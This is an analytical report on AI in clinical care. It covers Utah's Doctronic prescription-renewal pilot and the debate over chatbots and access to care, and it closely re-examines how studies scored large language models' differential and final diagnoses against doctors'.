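### Doctronic and Utah: narrow tasks, handed over in stages

The AI startup Doctronic and Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy are testing automation on one task, renewing prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. The office can relax state rules for companies that use AI. According to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026), the state's plan starts with physicians reviewing each decision before it goes to the pharmacy. If the pilot advances, they would review decisions only afterward.

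Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, made the company's case in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026). He argued that a renewal is usually low-risk because a clinician has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it. The remaining work is mostly checking for problems such as drug interactions, and the software can send borderline cases to a licensed provider. Waiting for an appointment is also risky, he argued, because patients run out of medicine. He said that failure to take medicines as prescribed leads to more than $100 billion a year in avoidable medical costs in the United States, and he attributed about 30% of that to people who can't get a renewal. He said that poor, rural and older people suffer most.

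On this view, a state can hand over a task like this in stages, comparing the AI's decisions with physicians' before reducing their role. Doctronic described its aim as "safe, evidence-based expansion of routine care access," in a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. Pavelle hopes that within two years AI will handle more of the routine work that needs no physician judgment.

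The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) denies that renewals are such work. In an April letter, quoted in Awesome Capital's *Utah Medical Board Wants AI Doctor Program 'Immediately Suspended'* (2026), it wrote that every refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making" to adjust doses, watch for side effects and make sure the drug still works. The American College of Physicians (2026) also wrote to the board in support of physician oversight. Lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, illustrates their concern. It can raise potassium to a dangerous level in a patient whose kidneys are failing, and the patient may feel fine. Software that asked only how the patient felt would miss the problem, which a doctor would find with a blood test.

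The board's argument depends on what doctors do when a renewal request arrives. Automation could lose something valuable if they look up the last blood test and notice that it is two years old, but it would lose little if a clinic approves most requests in a few seconds. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) asks what else the slower renewal process accomplished, and neither the company nor the board has answered that with data in its public arguments.

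Doctronic's supporting evidence is also only partly relevant to prescription renewals. Managed Healthcare Executive reported that a 2025 company study impressed the state. In it, the AI matched clinicians' diagnoses in four out of five urgent-care telehealth cases and their treatment plans in 99%. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from renewing a blood pressure pill, and the AI and a clinician can agree and both be wrong. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the state told the board that the platform was "operating safely at the standard of care." Physicians were still reviewing the renewals at the time, so that finding applies to the AI and its reviewers together.

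Another difficulty is where the handover to AI would stop. Pavelle would also like AI to prescribe for strep throat and recurrent urinary tract infections. Renewals seem safe mainly because a clinician has already made the decision, but when a patient has a sore throat, no clinician has yet decided whether it is strep, a virus or, rarely, an abscess. Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen called the pilot "a dangerous first step toward more autonomous medical practice." Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, did not find the task especially risky or impressive, but he too saw it as a "front door" to more valuable uses of AI. He welcomed those uses but asked whether a company that also sells to insurers would design its software around patients' health or drug spending.

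Utah's officials reject the suggestion that they are promoting a product. In their reply to the board, quoted in KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*, they wrote that their only interest in the outcome was finding the best policy for residents. They can also change or cancel the pilot. But Managed Healthcare Executive described the law that allows such pilots as an effort to attract AI companies. Officials who sincerely want the safest policy may still find it awkward to cancel a program the state has promoted.

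### The argument from access to care

A doctor with 30 years of practice in rural Indiana described, on the physicians' blog KevinMD (2026), a parent there whose child has a sore throat. She can't get an appointment that day, and the nearest urgent care clinic is 40 minutes away, so she guesses. On this view, anyone judging a chatbot's advice to her should compare it with her guess rather than with an examination she can't get.

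Robert Shpiner, an intensive care physician at UCLA, made a related argument in "Why Patients Ask the Chatbot First," a commentary in the July 2026 Annals of Internal Medicine. He thought warnings about inaccurate chatbots were correct but overlooked why people use chatbots. Patient Care Online's *Rethinking the Physician Response to Patient AI Use, With Robert Shpiner, MD* (2026) quotes him as writing that the attraction is "not that the tool is wise but that it is available."

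More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about their health, according to an OpenAI report cited in Columbia University's *Paging ‘Dr. ChatGPT’*. Many of them can't see a doctor soon or can't afford to. On this view, requiring a doctor to review the chatbot's output would not give these people a doctor, and companies that followed the rule strictly would have to take the chatbot away. A chatbot that is worse than a doctor may therefore still leave them better off.

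*Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care* analyzed Reddit posts and found users in this position. One had no access to any other mental healthcare. Another compared $20 a month for ChatGPT with the price of therapy. But a third had just left an emergency room "with zero idea what to do next" and used ChatGPT to understand the tests. This patient had received care but not an explanation, and Succi would consider providing one a suitable job for AI.

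The KevinMD blog post also cited some evidence of benefit. In a study of Ada Health's symptom checker, patients in a Portuguese private health network said where they planned to seek care before and after using it. Fewer than one in three chose an appropriate place beforehand, and nearly two in three did afterward. Physicians designed the tool for this purpose, so the result may not apply to a general chatbot. The blog post's author also develops a similar product.

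AI companies have good reason to like this argument, but their public statements don't go that far. OpenAI's disclaimer about diagnosis and Anthropic's requirement of professional review both assume that a clinician is available, and people who have no doctor can't use a chatbot to supplement one. The companies point to the demand but don't openly accept the role a chatbot would have to fill for people without care.

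Shpiner also opposes leaving patients alone with a chatbot. In Patient Care Online's *Patient AI Use and the Decline of Physician Trust*, he called the field a "wild west" and asked for more oversight. He mainly wants doctors to be easier to reach. He would also like medical practices to offer patients their own AI platform, with staff reading the conversations within a day or so, much as emergency department nurses check on patients discharged the day before. Staff would phone a patient who had reported bleeding from the ear. This kind of supervision could cover people at home, though a review the next morning might come too late for the breathless patient with a clot.

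The disputed premise is that people who use chatbots for health would usually get no care otherwise. In a poll by the health policy organization KFF, cited by Patient Care Online, about one in five people who used AI for health said they couldn't get an appointment or had no regular provider, and a similar share mentioned cost. More said they wanted quick answers, information before a visit, or privacy. These people may well have a doctor they could call, so the chatbot may replace or delay a visit. Patient Care Online reported that doctors see patients who waited because an AI tool or an influencer had made serious symptoms seem normal.

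A chatbot can also be worse than nothing for a person who has no regular doctor. Someone frightened by sudden breathlessness might go to bed instead of an emergency department if a chatbot says it is probably asthma. In Managed Healthcare Executive, Downing welcomed anything that kept people on their medicines, but he worried that in the longer term AI could become the default for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, while wealthier patients kept their doctors. Almost any product will pass if regulators always compare AI with the poor care that low-income patients now get.

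### The factual questions that divide them

Some of the disagreement is about values. Manrai told Harvard Magazine that people want other people to guide them through life-or-death decisions, and someone could hold that view whatever a trial found. Other parts of the dispute turn on facts that researchers could establish:

- Does an incomplete list of diagnoses lead to harm? Succi and Rao treat it as a sign that a model is unsafe, while Brodeur and colleagues gave credit for a list that contained the patient's actual disease. It would help to know which conditions the models left out. Omitting a blood clot in a breathless patient is far more serious than omitting a rare disease that a doctor could safely consider next week.

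- With the same limited information, do models do worse than doctors? Succi believes so, and the group in Boston found the opposite on the emergency records it studied. Only a test that gives both the same facts at the same moment, and marks their answers in the same way, can settle this.

- Is the weakness permanent? Succi attributes it to architecture, whereas Brodeur and colleagues expected newer models to do as well or better. Researchers could give the same cases to each new generation of models, though they would need some unpublished ones in case the models had already learned the answers.

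- What would people do without the chatbot, and how do they fare with it? Hutnyan (2026), in *Patient use of AI chatbots*, wrote that we know "next to nothing" about patients who use AI on their own. The scoping review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that most research on people seeking health information evaluated the chatbots' output or asked users about their experience. Few researchers observed what people did next.

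- Do doctors catch the AI's mistakes when they review its work? Succi's recommendation and the Utah board's objection both depend on this. If reviewers approve nearly everything, supervision mainly determines who takes the blame.

- Can software recognize the cases that are not routine? Doctronic's plan requires it to pass those cases to a clinician. Checking only the cases that the software flags would not reveal the ones it should have flagged, so reviewers also need to examine renewals that it completed without help.

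## What the 80 percent failure figure does and does not show

Much of the case for supervision rests on the finding that models failed at differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. Rao and colleagues counted a response as a failure if it left out anything in the MSD Manual's answer key or included anything extra.

### What counts as a failure

Suppose the manual lists six conditions for the breathless patient and its key includes five: a clot in the lung, pneumonia, a heart attack, heart failure and asthma. The key excludes the sixth, anemia, because nothing in the history or examination points to it. The patient has a clot. The table shows how five possible lists would fare.

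| The model's list | Correct decisions out of six | Result | Does the list prompt a search for the clot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything accepted except asthma | 5 | Fail | Yes |
| All six, including anemia | 5 | Fail | Yes |
| Everything accepted except the clot | 5 | Fail | No |
| The clot alone | 2 | Fail | Yes |
| Anemia alone | 0 | Fail | No |

The first and third lists both count as failures and get the same partial credit, even though a doctor could work quite well from the first, and relying on the third could kill the patient.

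The rule also makes failure likely for a model that judges most options correctly. If a model is right about each of six options 75% of the time, and each judgment is independent of the others, it gets all six right about 18% of the time (0.75⁶) and fails the other 82%. With ten options and 85% accuracy on each, it gets all ten right about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). To get half of its six-option lists right, a model would need to be about 89% accurate on each option.

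Treating errors as independent is a simplification. A model that misunderstands a case will probably misjudge several conditions at once, which concentrates its errors in fewer lists and leaves more lists perfect. In the extreme, a model with 75% accuracy could get every option right in three quarters of cases and every option wrong in the rest, for a failure rate of only 25%. A model with the same accuracy that made one or two mistakes in every list would fail every time. Still, the simple calculation is close to the reported result. Peter Attia MD estimated accuracy on the differential questions at about 75%, which would produce a failure rate of a little above 80% on six-option questions if errors were independent.

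In 2023, Rao and colleagues gave ChatGPT partial credit and reported 60.3% on differential diagnosis. By the same arithmetic, that accuracy would yield a perfect list about 5% of the time on six-option questions. A rise from about 60% to about 75% is a substantial improvement, even if most lists still contain a mistake. Succi, however, told Medical Economics that differential diagnosis had not improved much in three years. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the cases and marking changed between the two studies.

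There is a reasonable argument for the strict rule. Rao and colleagues present the failure rate as a measure of reliability, and a doctor who has to find the one missing condition in every list gets less help than the partial credit implies. Penalizing extra conditions also makes sense. Some researchers give full credit if the true diagnosis appears anywhere on the list, and allenlimd objected in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that this favors long, comprehensive answers. But the strict rule treats a harmless slip and a fatal omission alike.

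### The two headline numbers

In its press release, Mass General Brigham reported alongside the 80% figure that all the models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the information. The two figures almost certainly come from different scales, though most readers would assume they share one.

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots miss initial diagnoses 80% of the time* reports final-diagnosis failure rates below 40% for every model and as low as 9% for the best. The strict success rate therefore ran from a little over 60% to 91%, and Iraola Iribarren reported the same range. If the weakest models named the right disease only about 60% of the time, the claim that all of them exceeded 90% cannot refer to this measure. The claim fits raw accuracy, which gives partial credit, much better, although Peter Attia MD's estimate of 85% to 95% suggests that some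 models fell short of 90% on that measure too.

| Question type | Raw accuracy | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | About 75% | Under 20% |
| Final diagnosis | About 85% to 95% | About 60% to 91% |

The raw accuracies are estimates from the paper's charts, and the range of 85% to 95% covers management questions as well. The regression also indicates that raw accuracy gives partial credit. It estimated a difference of 21 percentage points in raw accuracy between final and differential diagnosis. Without partial credit, the difference would have to be at least 40 points, the smallest gap between the strict success rates.

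A question with a single correct answer can still be scored with partial credit. In 2023, the group gave a point for each option correctly chosen or left out. If the researchers scored the final diagnosis this way in the newer study, a model that picked the wrong disease out of five would still earn 60%, because it correctly left out three others. A model that failed 40% of the time would then have a raw accuracy of 84%, and one that failed 9% of the time would have about 96%. These numbers are close to the estimated range, but that doesn't prove the researchers used this scoring. On this assumption, a model with a raw accuracy of 90% would have named the wrong disease in a quarter of cases.

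The press release therefore seems to use the more flattering measure for final diagnosis and the harsher one for differential diagnosis. Models did worse on differential diagnosis by either measure, but the contrast between 90% success and 80% failure exaggerates the difference. Succi made the same mixed comparison when he told Medical Economics that he was struck by the size of the gap between the failure rate on one task and the performance on the other.

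Even the strict rates are not quite comparable. A model has only one chance to go wrong on a single-answer question, because picking the right option rejects all the others, but it has six chances on a six-option differential, where it must judge each option separately. A fairer comparison would also ask the model for the single most likely diagnosis before the test results are available.

Becker's Hospital Review added that the failure rate reached 100% for some models in certain scenarios. This sounds worse than it is, because the researchers also broke the rates down by age group, and 29 cases leave few in each. If a group has five differential questions, a model that fails 82% of such questions on average, and whose answers hardly change between runs, has a better than one in three chance of failing all five. With 21 models and several age groups, a few rates of 100% would be expected.

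### How the number changed in the news

A differential question asks which diseases a patient might have, not which one the patient has, so a model that leaves asthma off the list hasn't yet misdiagnosed anyone. Many reports left out this distinction. Rai (2026) wrote in the Indian newspaper Business Standard that chatbots had "misdiagnosed medical conditions in over 80 per cent of early clinical cases." The technology site Futurism wrote that models given ambiguous symptoms failed to produce "the correct diagnosis" upward of 80% of the time. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* reported that the models "got it wrong 80 per cent of the time."

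OECD's *AI Chatbots Frequently Misdiagnose Medical Cases, Study Finds* (2026), an AI-generated summary on a monitoring site, reported "incorrect medical diagnoses in over 80% of cases" when information was incomplete, and said error rates remained high even with full data. The latter claim contradicts the press release, but it fairly describes the weakest models, which missed the final diagnosis nearly 40% of the time.

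The study's misdiagnosis rate is the failure rate on final diagnosis, which ranged from 9% to just under 40%. That is serious, because the model had the test results and, in a case like that of the man with the narrowed heart valve, a scan report that named the disease.

Succi accurately told Healthcare Innovation that the models failed in "getting the full list." The press release said they failed to produce "an appropriate differential diagnosis," which is easier to misread because a doctor might well call a list with four of the five accepted conditions appropriate. HealthDay (2026) avoided the problem by reporting only that models had "poorer performance for generating differential diagnoses."

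### Did the models settle too early?

Rao and colleagues said the lists were wrong and also concluded that LLMs settle on a single answer too early, an error doctors call premature closure.

Others have since reported the claim as a finding of the study. 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty*, a summary for physicians, says the researchers found that LLMs do this consistently. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of scoring methods, says the study identified premature closure as a consistent failure. It also calls the study the clearest available evidence for scoring each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer.

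The published rates do not establish this, because a list counts as a failure whether it is too short or too long. Rao and colleagues do not report in the article how long the models' lists were or how many options the answer keys accepted.

Raw accuracy gives a rough clue to whether the models named one condition or several. Suppose a model names one condition, correctly, on a six-option question. If the key lists five conditions, the model has made only two correct decisions out of six, or 33%. It would score 50% if the key lists four, 67% if it lists three and 83% if it lists two. Models that give single answers could therefore average about 75%, but only if the keys are short, with two or three conditions. If the keys usually list four or five, the models must have named several conditions and got some wrong.

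Most models named the right disease once the test results arrived, even though their earlier answers stayed in the conversation. This suggests that they had not stuck with a wrong disease from the start, since a model that did would have failed the final diagnosis too. But it doesn't show that they considered the alternatives, because a model that happened to settle on the right disease early would also have succeeded.

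Researchers have better ways to test whether a model settles too early. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a general test built from select-all-that-apply questions, measures exact matches, precision (the share of a model's chosen options that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct options that it chose). It also compares the number of options chosen with the number that are correct. A model that settles too early would have high precision, low recall and too few choices. A model that lists every possible cause of breathlessness would have low precision, high recall and too many choices. Rao and colleagues could calculate all of these measures from the 16,254 responses they have already marked, provided the students recorded their decisions for each option.

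A more direct method is to change one fact in a case and see whether the model's diagnosis changes. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* describes MamaBench, a set of 217 pairs of cases in maternal and child health. The cases in each pair differ in one clinical detail that changes the correct diagnosis. MamaBench's developers found that models tended to keep giving the diagnosis that fit the original version. This supports the idea that LLMs can repeat an answer when the facts no longer support it, though the task differs from drawing up a list.

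The study shows that the lists were usually imperfect. Premature closure is a plausible explanation, and the researchers may have seen it in the responses, but they have not published numbers that distinguish it from other kinds of error.

### Reactions and later tests

The paper appears to have drawn no letter to the journal or formal reply by December 2026. The Nightly reported that OpenAI and Google declined to comment, DeepSeek and xAI did not respond, and Anthropic said it trains Claude to acknowledge its limits when people ask medical questions.

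Manso García, the Spanish general practitioner, gave the fullest independent reaction, telling Science Media Centre Spain that the study was robust and well designed. She thought its cases were closer to real practice than traditional multiple-choice tests, and that it countered enthusiasm based on simplistic metrics. She also warned that an experiment on written cases cannot establish what happens to patients, because it leaves out the doctor's interaction with the patient and the complexity of real settings. Her contrast with multiple-choice tests is a little generous, because the manual's questions unfold in stages but are still multiple choice, with several correct answers instead of one.

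Peter Attia MD was unusual in explaining that the two measures differ and that the stricter one gives no partial credit. It nevertheless accepted the researchers' interpretation. It argued that a model that is right 90% of the time may still lack the broader list needed to catch the other 10%, and it asked for evidence from real clinics before wider use.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) cites the study's gap between differential and final diagnosis but proposes a different way to mark a differential. The key for each case would identify acceptable alternatives and dangerous mimics, which are serious diseases that resemble the likely one. Markers would use a five-point scale, giving a 2 to a list that omits an important alternative and a 4 to one that covers the important alternatives in a sensible order. If the key marked the clot as dangerous, leaving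 it out would lower the score more than leaving out asthma. Markers would also judge a list by what was known at the time, not by the diagnosis that tests later confirmed. The MSD Manual's questions already meet that condition, since they ask what the history and examination cannot exclude.

Tests with other cases and scoring rules give mixed results on whether differential diagnosis is the weak stage. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 Reasoning on difficult cases, including many relapsed leukemias. The model scored 76.3% on diagnosis, 63.3% on treatment and 47.3% on the differential. GPT-5.2 is newer than any of the OpenAI models in the Mass General Brigham study, yet its 29-point gap between diagnosis and the differential is wider than the 21-point gap in that study.

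*AI Consilium* (2026) found the reverse. Of the 3,040 reports it scored, in which LLMs gave second opinions on a case, 80.9% received the maximum score for differential diagnosis. The final conclusions were much weaker, with 62.8% of the scores for one criterion at 0 or 1. It identifies forming a conclusion, "rather than generation of a plausible differential," as the main thing to improve. A plausible list is a lower standard than a complete one, which probably explains some of the disagreement. A hospital deciding how closely to supervise a model would need to know which standard its doctors require.

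### The conditions of the test

Rao and colleagues answer several possible objections by saying that they measured the models' baseline reasoning, not the best performance the models could achieve. This defends some features of the test better than others.

The researchers left web search and optional reasoning modes off, which probably made the models look worse than they would in everyday use. Reasoning models were four percentage points more accurate than the others in the regression. On a six-option question, a rise from 75% to 79% would increase the share of perfect lists from 18% to 24%, still leaving most lists imperfect. But that estimate comes from comparing different models, and turning reasoning on in the same model could have a larger or smaller effect. The researchers had good reason to disable search, because a model with web access could have looked up the manual's answers.

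Succi told Medical Economics that the team chose off-the-shelf models because patients and most primary care doctors use those rather than specialized medical systems. This is a fair reason for leaving out specialized systems, but a less convincing one for the test settings, since, as Peter Attia MD noted, the ordinary products can search the web, read attached documents and use extended reasoning. A patient who opens ChatGPT at home may be using something more capable than the model in the test. The study does not show whether it would produce a better list for a breathless patient.

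The public availability of the cases may instead have raised the models' scores, because the models could have seen the cases and their answers during training. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. The models' poor results on the differential suggest that they had not memorized those answers, but they could still have memorized the final diagnosis, which someone discussing a case online is more likely to mention than the full set of correct options. If so, prior exposure would have widened the gap between scores on the differential and the final diagnosis.

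Because a single student marked each response, a lenient marker could have lowered the failure rate and a harsh one could have raised it. Random marking errors tend to raise it, because one error is enough to fail a perfect list, while a list with a mistake passes only if a marking error cancels that mistake. The effect is small, however. If students misjudged 2% of options at random, the share of six-option lists marked perfect would fall from about 18% to about 16%.

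Rao and colleagues do not discuss marking in their limitations, but they describe the rubric as deterministic, meaning the same response should always get the same mark. Some indirect evidence supports this. Different students usually marked the three runs of a case, yet the models' scores hardly varied between runs. In the 2023 study, two scorers entered the answers into the manual's own web pages and had no discrepancies. Marking errors are therefore unlikely to explain a failure rate of 80%.

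Leaving doctors out of the test does not bias the models' scores, but it means there is no doctors' failure rate to compare with the models'. Doctors who judged 85% of options correctly would also fail about 80% of ten-option questions. They might disagree with the manual about a borderline condition such as anemia, and the strict rule would count each disagreement as a failure. The models' results would be alarming if doctors failed 30% of these lists, but if doctors failed 75%, the models would be doing about as well as the people meant to supervise them.

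Rao and colleagues reply that they did not design the study to compare models with clinicians. Yet in the same paper they contrast LLMs' reasoning with clinicians' reasoning, and Succi told Medical Economics that the models "still cannot reason with limited information the way a doctor can." He may be right, but supporting that claim requires studies in which doctors answered the same questions as the models.

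## Do models do worse than doctors when information is scarce?

Brodeur and colleagues gave doctors and a model the same notes on the same emergency patients, starting at triage, when the hospital knew least about them, and the model did better. At triage, OpenAI's o1 named the right disease, or one very close to it, for 67% of the patients, compared with 55% and 50% for two attending physicians (doctors who have finished their training). This is the most direct published evidence against Succi's view that models can't reason with limited information the way doctors can.

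### Seventy-six emergency patients

The researchers randomly selected the 76 patients from those who had come to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail on the method but covers 79 patients. All 79 arrived within the same two weeks, and the hospital admitted them to a general medical ward or intensive care.

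The researchers took information from each patient's record at three points. At triage, a nurse recorded the patient's age, sex, main complaint, vital signs and urgency rating, with a short comment and a presumptive diagnosis. The emergency physician's notes added the history, examination, laboratory results, imaging reports and the physician's reasoning. The last information came from the admitting team's notes.

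At each point, o1, the older model GPT-4o and the two physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 meant that the list included the patient's actual disease or something very close to it. The researchers had reformatted the lists to hide who had written them. When asked to guess, one scorer chose "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

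| Point of care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51 patients) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

The differences were statistically significant at the first two points but not at admission.

With only the triage notes, o1 got 11 fewer patients right than it did at admission, while the two physicians got 18 and 15 fewer. The sample is too small to show that o1 loses less accuracy than physicians when information is missing, but these results give no sign that it loses more.

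The scores of o1 and the physicians may have converged at admission partly because the notes by then contained the treating doctors' assessment, so a reader could score well by accepting it. The nurse's presumptive diagnosis may have helped in the same way at triage, though o1 and the physicians all saw it.

### The experiments on written cases

The other five experiments tested o1-preview, an early release of o1, on written cases. The doctors' scores came mostly from earlier studies of the same cases.

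On the 143 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the model put the correct diagnosis first 52% of the time. It also chose the right next test in 87.5% of the 136 cases where that question applied. To check whether the model had memorized the answers, the researchers compared cases published before and after its training data ended. Accuracy was 79.8% before and 73.5% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

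Physicians graded how well a model and other doctors documented the reasoning behind their diagnoses in 20 teaching cases. The model earned a perfect grade on 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians and 16 of 72 for residents (doctors still in training). Grading documentation favors models because busy doctors often leave out details that a model would write down.

The model led doctors by the most, 89% to 34%, on the five cases about what to do next for a patient. On six diagnostic cases that had never been public, the median score was 97% for the model and 74% for doctors. The estimated difference on those six was 20 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from just below zero to 41, so it was not quite statistically significant.

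The last of the five comes closest to testing uncertainty directly. It compared the model with 553 clinicians who had estimated the chance that a patient had a disease, both before a test and after a positive or negative result. The model's estimates were about as good as those of the older GPT-4, and the clinicians' estimates varied much more widely. The model's clearest advantage over the clinicians was in revising the probability of cardiac ischemia (poor blood supply to the heart) after a test.

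### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Rao and colleagues and another Boston team both tested o1, but their tests differed in nearly every respect. One team reported that o1 beat doctors at early diagnosis, while the other reported that models mostly failed at it.

| | Mass General Brigham test | Emergency department test |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 29 published teaching cases | 76 patients' hospital records |
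| Information behind the first list | Full history and examination | A nurse's triage notes |
| A successful list | Has every accepted condition and no others | Has the patient's disease, or one very close, among up to five |
| Optional reasoning settings | Off | High, according to allenlimd |
| Doctors on the same cases | None | Two |

The all-or-nothing rule for scoring lists probably explains most of the gap. Peter Attia MD estimates that the models in the Mass General Brigham test judged about 75% of individual options correctly. If they did as well on the patient's actual disease, they would have listed it about 75% of the time and still failed most questions under that rule. That 75% is close to o1's 72% in the emergency department after a physician had examined the patient.

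Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results show how much the marking rule can change a score. In *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, Dinc, Bardak and colleagues (2025) gave the model only the history and examination for 60 common cases, and its list included the true diagnosis every time. According to Peter Attia MD, all 21 models in the Mass General Brigham test, including this one, failed more than 80% of the differential questions. The two tests used different cases, so the comparison is imperfect, but no plausible difference in difficulty would explain a drop from 100% to less than 20% without the change in marking.

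The reasoning settings look less important. According to allenlimd, the *Science* paper ran o1 at high effort, with room for very long answers. o1 is built to reason before it answers, so it presumably did some reasoning in the Mass General Brigham test too. Dinc and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 with and without extended reasoning. The two versions tied on the common cases, and the version without extended reasoning had the highest accuracy of any model on the main diagnosis when the hard cases were complete. This is weak evidence because it comes from one model, and nobody has rerun the Mass General Brigham cases with reasoning turned on.

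Two of the differences should have made the Mass General Brigham test easier. Its models had a full history and examination, which is much more information than a triage note. They may also have seen the published cases in training, whereas o1 can't have memorized private hospital records. So neither the amount of information nor memorization can explain why the models looked worse in the Mass General Brigham test.

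The choice of patients could have affected the results. Every patient in the emergency test was ill enough to be admitted, so a list of serious diseases had a good chance of being right. People who write teaching cases tend to pick ones with several instructive alternative diagnoses, which are harder to list completely.

Either team could test much of this without new patients. Rao and colleagues could count how often the final diagnosis was already on the model's first list. Brodeur and colleagues could ask independent doctors which dangerous conditions the triage notes did not rule out, then check whether o1 and the physicians listed all of them.

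The count of diagnoses that a doctor must not miss is already close to the second test. The model's median across 18 teaching cases was 92%, so at least nine of its lists left something out and would have failed if the markers had required a complete set. The studies are quite compatible, because the model was good at listing the patient's disease but much less reliable at listing every dangerous possibility. There is no evidence that doctors were better at the second task.

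### Objections to the emergency result

The researchers call the emergency experiment a proof of concept, because decisions in an emergency department center on how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. A doctor with a breathless patient has to give oxygen and decide on a scan, and may do both correctly without naming the disease among the five most likely diagnoses. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, made a similar point in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. He objected to the press release's statement that the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions, because the model had written second opinions and had not managed any patients.

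Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London considered the restriction to text one of the study's main limits. It put the doctors at a greater disadvantage, because they would normally see the patient. The two physicians also specialized in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. The result shows that o1 beat two internists at interpreting someone else's notes, but the study did not compare o1 with the emergency physician who wrote some of those notes.

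The patients all came from one academic hospital. Faisal doubted that one can infer much about a 78-year-old with a head injury in London from results in Boston. He leads a project to build a European medical model, so he has a stake in the argument. Brodeur and colleagues concede that they studied only internal and emergency medicine and that results may differ in surgery, in other places and for other kinds of patients.

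Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield raised what may be the most serious safety objection, that the researchers didn't analyze which patients the model misdiagnosed. At triage, o1 missed the diagnosis in 25 of the 76 patients, who could disproportionately be elderly, speak little English or have unusual symptoms. The published figures also don't show which diseases it missed, and a model that misses fewer diagnoses than a doctor is not safer if it misses blood clots while the doctor misses urinary infections.

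The scoring also had weaknesses. The two markers gave the same score only 54% of the time before they settled their differences. According to the earlier version of the paper, they had also established each patient's final diagnosis, and one of them was Rodman, a senior author. This shouldn't have favored the model, because the markers didn't know who had written which list, but it does mean the standard was largely the judgment of two people.

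allenlimd's criticism, which also appeared as a letter on the *Science* website, is mainly about the written cases. On the difficult journal cases, nothing limited the length of the model's list. In a subset of 101 cases, its first choice was right 66.3% of the time and one of its first ten was right 81.2% of the time, so nearly 15 points came from having more guesses. The scoring for what to do next was more generous still. One question about unexplained weight loss offered 19 points spread over 22 items, with nothing deducted for useless tests, and a CT scan of the abdomen earned the same single point as asking whether the patient could afford food. For a patient with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, the model proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and the markers still rated the plan "helpful."

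This is a strong objection to the comparison of 89% with 34%. allenlimd notes that the model's lead was largest where the scoring rewarded long answers and small or absent where it didn't, as one would expect if length explained much of the lead. The doctors' answers also came from an earlier study with different graders.

This objection is weaker against the emergency experiment, which allenlimd considers the best part of the paper, because everyone was limited to five diagnoses. Allenlimd describes o1's 67% at triage as the share of patients whose diagnosis it ranked first, but a correct diagnosis anywhere on the list counted. A physician who listed only two likely diagnoses would therefore have been at a disadvantage against a model that always listed five. The researchers have not reported how long the lists were. Comparing only the first diagnosis on each list would show whether length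 affected the result.

In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers claimed "superhuman" performance in every experiment. They dropped both the word and the claim from the version in *Science*, where they acknowledge that o1 did not clearly improve on older models in the unreleased cases or in naming the diagnoses a doctor must not miss.

### Other tests and newer models

Dinc and colleagues also revealed cases in stages, and their results suggest that the effect of missing information depends heavily on the disease. In the 60 common cases, the best models named the right main diagnosis 98% of the time from the history and examination alone. In the 104 complex cases, which involved rare diseases or odd symptoms, the best score was 42% at that stage, 56% with basic test results and 83% with advanced ones. The pattern Succi describes therefore appears only in the complex cases, and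 the study did not test doctors. The marking was also fairly lenient, since a related disease of the same type counted as correct.

In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 125 questions from China's licensing examination for prenatal ultrasound to ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4 and two physicians, one senior and one mid-career. Overall, the senior physician scored 90%, the models 84% to 86% and the mid-career physician 80%, but these differences were not significant. The results for three of the question types are more relevant here.

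| Question type | Senior physician | Mid-career physician | ChatGPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single clinical case (20 questions) | 95% | 65% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Linked questions on an unfolding case (47) | 94% | 77% | 89% | 96% | 91% |
| Several correct answers (21) | 71% | 81% | 76% | 57% | 81% |

Guo and colleagues concluded from the first row that models retrieve knowledge well but reason poorly about patients. That is hard to accept, because in the second row all three models beat the mid-career physician on questions that Guo and colleagues themselves describe as requiring sustained reasoning as the clinical information changes. The gap in the first row comes from 20 questions and one excellent doctor. It could mean that models fall short of real experts, but the other doctor did no better than the models.

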